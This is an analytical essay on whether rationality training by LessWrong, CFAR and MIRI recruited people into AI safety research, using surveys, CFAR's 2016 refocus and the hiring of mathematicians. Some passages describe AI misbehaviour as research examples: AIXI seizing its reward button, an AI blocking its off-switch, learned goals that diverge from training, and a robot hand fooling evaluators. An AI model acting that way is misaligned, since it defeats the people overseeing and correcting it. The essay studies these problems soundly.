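The site's founder thought AI was the greatest danger, but at most one reader in six named it in any of these years. Readers named an engineered pandemic most often every year. The share naming AI did not grow, and chance alone might produce a dip about as large as the one in 2012.

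The survey question probably understates how many readers were worried about AI. The median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2080 in *2011 Survey Results* and 2090 in *2014 Survey Results*, so many readers expected the dangerous period to begin near the question's deadline or after it. A reader could also think that a pandemic was the most likely way for 90% of humanity to die, but that AI was the most likely cause of extinction. And people who want to do good may choose to work on a less likely disaster because far fewer people may be working on it.

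The 2014 survey asked readers how far they agreed with MIRI's mission, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the 1,412 answers averaged 3.9. But at least three quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR. The mean gift was $512, so a few people must have given a lot. The number who worked in or studied AI of any kind was 43 in 2011 and 42 in 2014, although the later survey had 400 more respondents. There were hardly any jobs in AI safety in those years, so this is a harsh test of whether readers would choose to work on it. Still, it suggests that they could approve of the cause for years without changing profession.

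### Longer membership and greater concern

One commenter on the 2011 results measured how strongly people were attached to the site by averaging their karma (the points other users had awarded them), how much of the Sequences they had read, and how long they had been on the site. In a sample of 822, the more attached members more often named AI as the most likely catastrophe, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought a catastrophe of some kind was more probable. The commenter reported that these differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they were.

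In the same analysis, attached members put a higher probability on human-caused global warming and a lower one on the existence of God. On warming, at least, they were closer to the scientific consensus, as training predicts. They also gave a higher probability to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky argues for at length in the Sequences but which still divides physicists. And they were less likely to prefer monogamy. Training in reasoning seems unlikely to explain that preference, but a social circle could, or the site might have attracted people with unconventional tastes.

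They were also more libertarian, but this depended almost entirely on how long they had been members. The commenter guessed that Overcoming Bias had drawn libertarians in the early days, which would be a selection effect. When the commenter dropped length of membership from the measure and kept karma and reading, the link with politics disappeared but the link with AI remained. So the early arrival of people who already worried about AI cannot fully explain that link.

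Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them, was popular on LessWrong. The members most attached to the group gave it a lower chance of working than other readers did, but were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. This suggests that they thought it was worth trying despite the low odds. If they had simply absorbed the group's enthusiasm, they should have been the most confident that it would work. But other members can see who signs up, so some may have done so to gain approval.

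The link between attachment to the site and concern about AI could also arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people discover the site and 150 of them already think AI is the most likely catastrophe. Three years later, 40% of those 150 are still reading because the site discusses what worries them, but only 20% of the other 850 are. That leaves 60 readers who hold this view and 170 who don't, so 26% of veterans hold it, compared with 15% of newcomers. A survey taken at one moment would show concern rising with length of membership.

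The link between reading more of the Sequences and worrying about AI has the same ambiguity. The essays may have caused the worry, or people who were already worried may have kept reading. Only 253 of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 had read nearly all of the essays. The attached members also reported higher IQs, and people with high scores may be more likely both to finish long books and to find abstract arguments about AI persuasive.

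Survey results also depend on who responds. A critic of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* complained that LessWrong had advertised it on its main page, while Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed it out. The critic expected the results to exaggerate how much effective altruists cared about AI. LessWrong's own surveys could have the same bias if its keenest members were the most willing to fill in a long form.

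If training explains the concern about AI risk, veterans should also reason better in general. The surveys tested this by asking people for a date and how confident they were of being close. In 2011, readers did better than an untrained comparison group. In 2012, when asked for the year of Thomas Bayes's birth, readers who were about 50% confident were right only 17% of the time. Around 210 people with at least two years on the site and 100 points of karma did no better. This is a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the veterans had learned nothing, because one awkward question can mislead everyone.

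In 2014 the analysts identified an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor": people who supported MIRI's mission also tended to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, expect cryonics to work and think that someone now alive would reach the age of 1,000. People might hold all these views because they reasoned their way to each one, or because they adopted them together as followers. Support for MIRI correlated slightly more strongly with expecting such a long life (0.29) than with accepting many worlds (0.26), although Yudkowsky spent far more of the Sequences on quantum mechanics than on ageing. This suggests that part of the pattern comes from a taste for futuristic ideas that people already had. Each of these correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in support for MIRI.

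The analysts thought it odd that MIRI's supporters seemed less inclined to believe in global catastrophe. They had probably misread their variable as the chance of a catastrophe, when it measured the chance of reaching 2100 without one. Its average was 72% and its median 80%, almost the same as earlier years' answers about the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the analysts did misread it, MIRI's supporters were more pessimistic than other readers, as one would expect.

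A panel study would distinguish the explanations much better, because it would follow the same people from their first week on the site and count those who left. A rough version was possible, since 757 respondents to the 2014 survey had taken an earlier one, and the analysts could have linked their answers if people had used a private code. Researchers could also compare readers who had finished the Sequences alone with equally well-read people who went to meetups. If only the meetup-goers were worried about AI risk, group influence would be the likely cause, unless worried people had sought out the meetups. The cleanest test would be to admit workshop applicants at random, as CFAR did in a small 2012 trial, and ask both those admitted and those turned away some years later what they worked on.

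### Good reasoners elsewhere

Superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project picked for their accuracy, are about the closest thing to a supply of proven reasoners from outside the community. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts for several months of forecasting and debate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI specialists, and that the debate barely narrowed the gap.

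This counts against the idea that good reasoning alone leads people to worry about AI. Training might still matter if the Sequences teach something that forecasting tournaments do not reward, such as how to follow an argument about unprecedented events. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolve within a year or so, and may have relied too much on past rates of change. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much sooner than either group had expected, and the superforecasters' predictions were less accurate than the other group's.

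A low probability need not keep anyone out of the field, either. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who "shuts up and multiplies", in Yudkowsky's phrase, might well decide to spend a career reducing that risk. Most superforecasters have not done so, which suggests that willingness to act on such a calculation is separate from skill at estimating probabilities, though the Sequences try to teach both.

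Selection and group influence also affect professionals. Between 2012 and 2014, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. The speculative group had presumably chosen those fields because such possibilities already interested them, and then spent their careers among colleagues who shared that interest.

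### CFAR narrows its aim

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the organisation (Leo and Pablo, 2020). For its first four years, CFAR described itself as cause-neutral. If training leads people to AI risk, this was the right way to run CFAR, and the founders could expect a steady share of participants to decide by themselves to work on the problem.

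In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (3 December 2016), Salamon announced that CFAR would try to improve thinking among "the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She named three groups: students, researchers and managers in AI who cared about the problem and wanted to think better; effective altruists choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works, even in a subject as confusing as AI safety. She judged that these people could do the most for humanity's chances of survival per dollar CFAR spent.

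Salamon argued that AI safety was not mainly short of supporters. Newspapers, President Obama and thousands of signatories to an open letter were by then discussing the subject. The shortage, she thought, was in "collective epistemology", the ability of people to work out together what is true. Making AI safe was a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions good enough for others to copy. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills and refrain from promoting its staff's own views on AI strategy. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score. (A commenter pointed out that boosting a Brier score makes it worse.)

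She also had organisational reasons. CFAR had spent months looking for a simple mission, and she compared the change with the Singularity Institute's reform under Luke Muehlhauser, who had replaced chaos with a structure people could understand. She asked readers who would miss the general teaching whether they would rather have bad reasoning skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who had them.

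This reverses the order of the indirect strategy. CFAR would now look for people who had already become interested in AI risk, or were close to it, and teach them rationality.

Salamon disputed that CFAR was giving up rationality for AI. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) described the change in one sentence for people to agree or disagree with, and Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button". Her own formula for the mission was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She thought this very different from giving up rationality for AI, but admitted that she had not worked out how to say it clearly.

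A government might pay for pure mathematics because secure codes have come out of it, and still tell the mathematicians to follow the mathematics wherever it leads, since people who think only about codes would miss the discoveries that make new codes possible. In the same way, the last part of Salamon's formula is the reason for having the organisation, and the first part is how its instructors should behave when they teach. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2009 about ulterior motives and a pure heart. But outsiders can't see whether the instructors are keeping to the first part, and when there are more applicants than places, whoever chooses among them will do so on the basis of existential risk.

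### Objections and replies

One supporter of AI safety worried that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view that AI safety is important, when they should think it through for themselves. By Salamon's argument, this would be a serious loss, because she cared more about producing better thinkers than about gaining supporters.

Salamon answered on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if staff thought some of it misleading or likely to pull them towards the wrong conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers on any side and avoid any method that would work less well if students knew what lay behind it. This is a good rule, and stricter than most teachers would accept, because it excludes every kind of covert steering. But it governs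 only what the staff do, and a student who spends four days in a house where nearly everyone worries about AI will notice what the others think without the instructors' help.

A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011 made the most detailed case against the change. He argued that if the staff work almost entirely with people who worry about AI, and also spend their evenings with them, they will be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that support that worry. Even honest staff would learn less, because people drawn to AI risk may think alike, and other people might have found different techniques. He added that AI risk is an especially bad subject for testing a method of reasoning, because nobody can check whether their work on it is succeeding. Someone working on global warming can check the temperature, and someone who has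 spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead knows that they are failing. He also asked how many AI risk experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failure if CFAR had trained them all.

CFAR's use of internal double crux supports his view. CFAR favoured the technique largely because it persuaded people to take AI risk seriously, and used it at AI workshops, where the temptation to choose techniques for that reason would be strongest. However, the staff also had AI risk in mind before 2016, and calling CFAR neutral had not prevented the same temptation.

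Another commenter proposed testing the lawyer's fear with two copies of CFAR that had the same staff, one neutral and one devoted to AI safety. They would work separately for two years, and then each would write a curriculum for the other. If the neutral copy wrote the better course for AI researchers, specialising would have slowed the work down. Nobody could run this experiment, but it makes the disagreement precise, because both sides wanted whatever would help AI researchers most.

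One commenter, defending CFAR, said that AI researchers might dismiss the danger because admitting it would mean their own work was harmful, and that training could help them notice this. A critic replied that an AI safety researcher has just as strong a motive to believe in the danger, since without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both are right, so a course that warns students about only one of these motives isn't general training in reasoning.

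The lawyer was happy for CFAR to specialise somewhat by running seminars for AI researchers, which would let it apply its theories to a real problem. But he objected to it raising the share of its effort spent on AI safety from about half to all. He thought this would increase AI risk, because losing variety would do more harm than the extra seminars would do good. A defender replied that counting seminars would miss the benefit. When everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, and knows that the others know it too, they can make plans that depend on one another. Nobody could rely on that shared commitment if CFAR kept presenting itself as roughly neutral. The defender added that seeing CFAR give up neutrality for AI safety might persuade some outsiders to take the cause seriously.

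The change could also put off participants and donors. One participant, who had enjoyed a workshop that May, said they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They liked rationality but doubted much of what MIRI said about AI, and they worried about what their friends would think. Several people who thought AI safety extremely important told Salamon that CFAR should therefore stay neutral, so that it could reach people whom an open focus on AI would scare away. One reader summed up CFAR's role until then as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", x-risk being short for existential risk. A defender of the change replied that fewer newcomers would be fine, perhaps even better, if they were more relevant to AI safety.

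Salamon replied that the general workshops would continue, and that CFAR would spend about as much effort on developing them as before, because a varied community improves the art of rationality and because CFAR still needed the fees. On another occasion she said that without these workshops CFAR would be like a table with too few legs, and that its unusual techniques needed to be tried on many kinds of thoughtful people. This partly answers the lawyer's objection, but it also made the announcement harder to interpret. An early version included a note that gave the aim as "explicitly AI Safety" and then listed all the general work that would continue. Salamon deleted the note after a reader pointed out how much the framing mattered.

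Some critics doubted CFAR's candour. One donor had already been giving less because CFAR seemed to favour certain causes while calling itself neutral, and would give nothing more now that it had "come out of the closet". Salamon partly conceded the point about the past, writing that she had "goofed this up", especially with Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning rather than deviousness, comparing it with someone promising a friend to finish a project by Tuesday and then failing to do so.

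That comparison is rather generous to Salamon, since a late project disappoints a friend, whereas a co-founder who is mistaken about an organisation's purpose may give it years of work. If she had AI risk in mind from the start, as a sympathetic commenter who had talked with her believed, the early participants were also part of a recruitment effort, many of them without knowing it. Others took the admission well. One reader felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR would be open about its goals. A blogger imagined how the change would look if the favoured cause were deworming children in poor countries, and still concluded that if CFAR already had the aim, it was better to admit it.

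Effective altruists had the same argument some years later. *The soul of EA is in trouble* considers the claim that groups which recruit mainly for AI safety are only being more honest when they say so, and argues that this begs the question. If organisers really wanted people to do the most good, whatever that turned out to be, then a neutral process had value of its own, and something is lost when an openly stated conclusion replaces it. Stating a fixed aim openly is better than concealing it, but members still aren't being invited to work out for themselves what does the most good.

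Some readers would have preferred that CFAR keep its name for general rationality and start a separate group for AI, just as GiveWell had split off Open Philanthropy instead of changing its own direction. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or staff to also run a good neutral organisation. Galef was going to start a small project within CFAR, called Convergence, to help people in technology, universities and effective altruism talk through their disagreements. It would take no position on AI. Critch supported the refocus "whole-heartedly". He thought CFAR had gained breadth of perspective from its years as a generalist and should start trading some of it for a more direct effect.

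### Too few recruits or too little time

Salamon did not say that neutral teaching had failed, but she gave no figures for how many participants in the general workshops had turned to AI risk. If many had, her announcement would have been a natural place to mention it. In the discussion of *CFAR's new mission statement*, one reader asked how the earlier workshops for machine-learning researchers and on AI safety strategy had turned out. Another wanted evidence that CFAR's students were unusually well placed to help the world, compared with others of the same IQ in rich countries.

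CFAR's defenders pointed to one large success. Its alumni had helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. After the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research. Two of the founders, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had attended CFAR workshops, and CFAR may have helped them organise and find volunteers. But Tallinn was supporting the Singularity Institute before CFAR existed, so his interest in AI risk cannot have begun at a workshop.

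The lawyer had expected training in clear thinking to produce rationalist tycoons, mayors, professors and Olympic athletes, whose success would attract more people. Five years later he saw some happy families, an annual party and a couple of research institutes. His complaint was more about the power of the training than about anyone's choice of cause, but it still matters for recruitment, because a neutral programme depends on a wide and growing intake to make up for the many students who choose something else.

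CFAR could have had good reason to specialise even if its neutral teaching was working as its founders hoped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general workshop for 25 people leads one participant to enter AI safety who otherwise would not have. A workshop for 20 people already in the field or about to enter it might make each of them 15% more effective, which is equivalent to adding three researchers. An organisation with only a few instructors should then run the second kind. This argument gets stronger as more people enter the field by other routes, because there are more of them to teach.

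Urgency supports the same conclusion, because someone who expects dangerous systems soon cannot wait years for newcomers to become useful. Salamon did not base her announcement on a shorter deadline, but one of her defenders wrote that critics would be more sympathetic if they shared the staff's sense of urgency. A critic of the mission statement questioned whether uncertainty about the best direction was a reason to commit to just one. He wrote that an organisation, unlike a driver unsure of the road, can go in several directions at once. That is truer of a large organisation than of CFAR, which Salamon thought was too small to pursue every opportunity without doing all of them badly.

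CFAR's refocus in 2016 is therefore modest evidence that neutral teaching brought in few recruits, and better evidence that its leaders no longer thought waiting for them was the best use of their time. It also makes the later careers of alumni harder to interpret. Before 2016, the training might have led a participant into AI safety. Afterwards, CFAR chose many students because they were already heading that way, so a high proportion of alumni in the field would mostly reflect its admissions. In *We're on the cusp of being able to maybe buy a permanent venue*, Salamon said she suspected that donations to CFAR were among the best ways to relieve the shortage of talent in AI risk, because they paid for free programmes that could select people for their importance to AI. She added that she knew of no good way to measure the effect.

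## Do the people reached have the skills for AI safety research?

The indirect strategy needed enough of the people it reached to be able to do AI safety research already, or to acquire that ability. After 2016, CFAR chose students who cared about AI risk, but caring about the risk does not make someone able to do the research. The Singularity Institute believed that hardly anyone had this ability.

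### What a Friendly AI researcher had to do

The Institute's clearest description of the job is a passage that Muehlhauser quoted in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. A "Friendly AI programmer" specialises in looking at a piece of mathematics and seeing what it would do in the real world. The example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal agent. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its definition is exact. Leaving out some detail, AIXI chooses the actions that give the largest value of

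Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

Each q is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent observes, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The rewards the agent would receive under that program are r₁ to rₘ. The sum runs over every program that fits what the agent has seen so far, and short programs count for more, which favors simple explanations.

A Friendly AI programmer should notice two flaws in the AIXI formula and then has to write a better one. Many readers would see only a formula for an agent that learns about its world and does well in it. The first flaw is that the bracket contains only the reward. If the owners give the reward by pressing a button, AIXI will try to take control of the button, because it would collect more reward that way than by continuing to earn it. The second is that the programs generate the agent's observations but do not contain the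 agent, so AIXI cannot represent its own destruction and might drop an anvil on its own head.

General reasoning helps with some of this. A reader of the Sequences who lacked the mathematics could follow both criticisms once somebody explained them, but could not find the faults in the equation or write its replacement. A mathematician might prove theorems about AIXI for years without considering what it would do to the person holding the button. The Institute wanted people who could do the mathematics and also think about such consequences.

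In June 2012 Muehlhauser said the team's members would need roughly the mathematical ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school pupils, because they would have to invent a great deal of new mathematics. They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed that no hedge fund could hire them away along with what they knew. He called these people "superhero mathematicians" and thought the number alive might be very close to zero.

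The olympiad awarded just under 300 medals that year, so a decade produces about 3,000 medallists. Suppose one in ten is rational enough, one in ten of those is altruistic and trustworthy enough, and one in ten of the remainder would give up every other career for AI safety research. That would leave three people per decade, although these fractions are invented.

Muehlhauser concluded that the Institute would have to create some of its researchers. Mathematical ability seemed harder to change than the other qualities, so he thought the Institute should start with people who had it, teach them about AI risk and rationality, keep the few who became committed, and give the best of those a three-month trial. Yudkowsky had written for a general audience in 2009, but by 2012 the Institute planned to focus on students who had passed a demanding mathematics test before they were taught rationality.

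One reader of the plan thought a highly rational person would be fairly uncertain that AI was the best cause and ready to change their mind, so the Institute could not easily demand both rationality and deep commitment. A reader also asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, since the plan seemed to make him the one philosophical thinker among a group of mathematicians. Separately, someone who had met many stars at the informatics olympiad and had since begun a PhD doubted that contests select for research ability. They had found that solving small problems quickly is a different skill from predicting which line of work will be fruitful and building up a body of results.

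### Looking for young mathematicians

Muehlhauser listed ways to find such people in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012).

| Proposal | Cost given |
|---|---|
| Run SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for school pupils with exceptional mathematical ability | About $30,000 |
| Print the first chapters of HPMOR cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading mathematics and computer science departments | Estimate in progress |
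| Send the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* to lists of bright students | Estimate in progress |
| Sponsor and attend events such as the olympiad and TopCoder's contest for schools | Estimate in progress |
| Have mathematically able people who already worry about AI talk to promising students, then pass them on to the next person | Estimate in progress |
| Write up the open problems in Friendly AI and send them to anyone interested | None |

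The Institute was already working on the first three proposals and needed more money for the rest. Only one proposal had a firm price, about 6% of what the Institute had been spending per year. The last proposal does not depend on rationality training. Muehlhauser hoped that attractive problems would draw in people who did not think AI risk was important, as such problems do in other branches of mathematics.

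He wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas, had less status to lose and were better at inventing new mathematics. Commenters mostly attacked the claim about mathematics. One asked whether the Institute would turn away the mathematical physicist Edward Witten, who was then 60, and Muehlhauser said it would not. Another summarised a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found that mathematicians' output peaks around age 30 and later falls to less than a quarter of that level, while the average quality of each contribution stays about the same. The same commenter then remembered once citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists were the most productive. The case for youth did not depend on the claim about mathematics, because a 20-year-old gives up much less than a professor by taking up a subject with no jobs in it.

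Muehlhauser called HPMOR one of the Institute's best tools for this kind of recruiting and wrote that a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, but he gave no figure. In 2013 he offered somewhat better evidence, this time about people who had become involved with MIRI. When he asked newly useful people, such as donors and workshop participants, how they had found the organisation, HPMOR had become the most common answer. He did not say how many of these people there were or how many were mathematicians.

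As an advertisement, HPMOR only had to appeal to people who already had the right talents, and its story about a boy who applies the scientific method to magic suited that purpose quite well.

One commenter on the proposals, a 20-year-old second-year mathematics student, was already convinced of AI risk and wanted to become a researcher. The student asked how to find out whether they could do research, how to demonstrate it, and which textbooks to read. Muehlhauser gave them a colleague's email address. Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky spend an hour listing the books an ideal collaborator would have read. The student already accepted everything the essays were meant to persuade people of, and now needed a supervisor.

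### SPARC and the summer fellows

SPARC first ran from 6 to 13 August 2012. It was free, and the organisers recruited some of the pupils by writing to them directly. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch describes the 2013 camp as being for high school students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. CFAR organised that camp with two olympiad alumni, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then PhD students at Berkeley and Stanford. The other instructors included Critch and two other mathematicians.

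The first SPARC camp had no classes on existential risk. Muehlhauser expected it to attract young talent towards "efficient altruism in general", so SPARC kept the original strategy's cause neutrality but not its open admissions. A commenter doubted that the camp would do better than older mathematics camps, which had experienced teachers and far more money, and suggested recruiting from their alumni a few years later. Muehlhauser replied that those camps did not teach what SPARC taught or put their students in touch with the Institute. He then asked how the commenter would measure effectiveness, and the commenter was not sure.

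A 17-year-old who attended SPARC in 2012 would be about 31 now and might well be working in AI, but so might other 31-year-olds who were among their country's best school mathematicians. Only random admission, as in CFAR's small trial that year, could have shown what effect SPARC had.

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was for adults and openly about AI. CFAR first ran it for MIRI in July 2015, as a three-week programme to improve participants' ability to do technical research on making very capable AI safe. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes a 16-day programme with 14 people, from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat, so about a quarter of the programme was rationality training. After a day's rest, participants spent two days on a course in MIRI's research agenda and three days working together on research topics. In 2017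 there were 50 applications for 20 places, and the next year MIRI reported more than 170 for 30, so the share of applicants who could get in fell from 40% to under 18%.

MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. This was a good result from three weeks' work for an organisation with so few researchers. But MIRI had invited people with technical training who were interested in AI safety, and it did not say how many of the three it would have hired without the programme. It described the programme's main purpose as developing problem-solving skills, but gave no comparable figures for these.

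MIRI did not count publications either. It described the 2018 programme as more mathematical than the last and said that it ended with many new analyses and lasting collaborations. Its best-known product is probably *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Evan Hubinger and others began there. They argued that training may produce a system that pursues goals of its own, and that these goals may match the training goal only during training. Safety researchers have been testing versions of this idea since, so at least one summer led to influential work.

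By August 2019 the programme was in its fifth year. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who already had a serious interest in making technical progress. The first skill the programme promised to improve was still "Doing rationality inside a human brain", but applicants now needed a technical background and an interest in AI.

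### A workshop that was also a job interview

MIRI and CFAR staff also ran the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. A staff member who posts as colm said that these lasted five days, took place about every two months, and included more computer science and less mathematics than the summer programme. According to one later account, some CFAR staff developed them from CFAR's ordinary workshops, partly to find people who might work on MIRI's projects. MIRI said in 2018 that the workshops were very useful for getting to know potential research staff.

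Arthur, a participant, described his experience in *AIRCS Workshop*, a post subtitled "How I failed to be recruited at MIRI". He had applied for an internship at MIRI, attended a workshop, and was not hired. He warned that the rejection had probably drastically affected how he wrote about the workshop.

Arthur recalls in *AIRCS Workshop* that on the last night the recruiter talked with staff and participants about how much MIRI's people enjoyed recruiting, because it let them work with extremely interesting people. They also discussed how hard such people were to find. Arthur was still waiting for his answer and found this extremely awkward. He supposed that an organisation might reasonably avoid rejecting a stranger who was still staying in its building. The recruiter replied that he had not been worried about damage to the venue and had needed to talk to his colleagues before deciding.

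Arthur was an expert in logic and automata theory (the study of abstract machines). Another staff member, who had been to eight or ten of these workshops, thanked him for providing exactly the expertise the staff member needed at that moment. Arthur wanted to work at MIRI, and his specialty was close to its own subject, but MIRI rejected him. His rejection illustrates how few of the people the strategy reached could meet MIRI's requirements, even after several rounds of selection, though it could also reflect a poor fit or a shortage of places.

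It also illustrates a drawback of combining teaching with recruitment. CFAR's techniques work best when people speak frankly about their doubts and weaknesses, which a job applicant has good reason to hide. Arthur acknowledged that staff were attentive to how participants felt, and that many participants had not come for a job.

### Three critics in October 2013

Steinhardt helped run SPARC but had doubts about MIRI's choice of recruits. On 27 October 2013, he joined Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, to question Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all five had approved.

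Muehlhauser said that technical research attracted more intelligent people than strategy research did, and that he wanted the smartest people in the world working on both. Steinhardt called this oversimplified because people have different relevant skills, and he was "not sure mathematicians have the optimal skillset for this", according to the transcript from MIRI (2014). He doubted it because he expected statistical methods to be central both to building capable systems and to checking their safety, and thought logic-based methods were unlikely to reach human-level AI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted something closer to proof for the part of a system that rewrites itself. He argued that a system that has behaved well 10,000 times may still fail once it becomes much more capable, because its situation will no longer resemble the tests.

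The conversation also revealed how MIRI had chosen one of its main problems, the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent reasoning about its own successors. MIRI had been asking mathematicians to work on this problem, and Steinhardt had assumed that it was a real obstacle on the way to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said that it might never come up in a finished design. He valued it because he could state it crisply enough for other people to start work, which was true of very few of his problems. MIRI therefore needed mathematicians partly because it had picked a problem that suited them.

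Karnofsky thought MIRI could get more researchers either by interesting mathematicians or by recruiting academics in Steinhardt's field. He favoured the academics because he thought the problem was far too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky. He believed it would need a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people.

Karnofsky thought the one important thing academics lacked was the habit of choosing a problem because it matters. (The participants called this "cause neutrality", a term CFAR used in a different sense.) He expected good academics' other apparent failings to disappear if MIRI could get them to work on Friendly AI for any reason at all. Yudkowsky replied that supplying the missing habit "kind of is the whole CFAR strategy", except that CFAR was meant to supply several other habits too. Karnofsky was proposing to skip this step. A researcher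 who takes up a problem for money, or because it is interesting, does not need to have reasoned their way to its importance.

Yudkowsky's main example of another missing skill was self-criticism. Computer security experts invent a scheme and then attack it, but he saw people invent schemes for Friendly AI and stop there. His visitors had several answers:

- Steinhardt's supervisor often told him off for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least one academic had the skill.
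- Karnofsky thought people were careless about Friendly AI because they did not take it seriously, and that a whole field can be self-critical even if its members are not.
- Amodei found the evidence circular, because every example came from Friendly AI, where Yudkowsky was also the judge of what counted as a good idea.

Steinhardt added that MIRI should not judge newcomers on their proposals for at least their first 100 hours, and should look for more general skills instead. He argued that judging their proposals that early would be like judging Yudkowsky on how well he could program a learning algorithm he had never studied.

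Near the end, Yudkowsky posed an actual problem, which was to design an AI that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps or so and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine the mind runs on, and that the AI would build itself a new machine without it as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can while always obeying a rule to halt on the signal. Yudkowsky answered that this AI would block the button so that the signal never came. Steinhardt agreed and said he now understood the problem, though he thought researchers should solve some other problems first.

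Both could have cited this exchange as evidence for their view. An able computer scientist had twice missed the difficulty, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but he saw it within minutes once somebody explained it. This suggests that a good technical education and a patient colleague may be enough.

They also disagreed about how to present such problems. Amodei thought that academics could work from a description in plain English, since they are trained to make problems precise. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before he could hand it over. According to MIRI's (2014) notes on another conversation, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger obstacle than the long chain of reasoning behind MIRI's worry. He would start from the harm that badly engineered systems cause and point out that people were relying on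 them more. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, but some people were not excited by it. If Steinhardt was right, academics did not need the Sequences to prepare them for the argument, because MIRI could have described the problem in terms they already accepted.

### Mathematicians and experiments

Most AI safety research now consists of experiments on large neural networks. Researchers train models and try to provoke bad behaviour, or look inside a network for the cause of something it did. They need to program well, design fair tests and interpret noisy results, but they seldom have much use for logic. During the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky then argued that the new kind were less mysterious than the old, and Steinhardt partly agreed. But MIRI was recruiting people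 to work on a kind of AI that nobody went on to build.

The critics tried their own approach in 2016, when Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes several problems mostly in plain English. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Many machine learning researchers took up these problems without any training in rationality, much as Amodei had predicted.

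Steinhardt had also told Yudkowsky that he would like MIRI to study how an AI could learn what people want, a question he had heard from Christiano. Four years later Christiano, Amodei and others reported an experimental answer. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the AI was trained to do what that model predicted people would prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Companies later used this basic method to train chatbots.

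But Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that an AI that learns what people approve of will also learn how to fool them. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The field had a use both for the experimenters' work, which produced the method, and for Yudkowsky's kind of thinking, which let him predict how it would fail.

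Steinhardt's doubt therefore looks largely right, but mathematical talent was still a reasonable thing to look for, since he and Christiano were both olympiad alumni who did well in experimental work. MIRI's mistake was to treat this talent as almost the only technical requirement and then direct it mainly at problems in logic. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, did make progress on these problems. In 2016 he and his colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had hoped for serious progress on any one of its open problems within five years, and its director thought Garrabrant had quickly made such progress on two or three. The result is admired, but few people who run experiments on language models use it.

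Skill at contest mathematics is also less scarce than it was in 2012 because AI systems now have it, so a team that needs it no longer has to rely only on people.

### Yudkowsky's verdict

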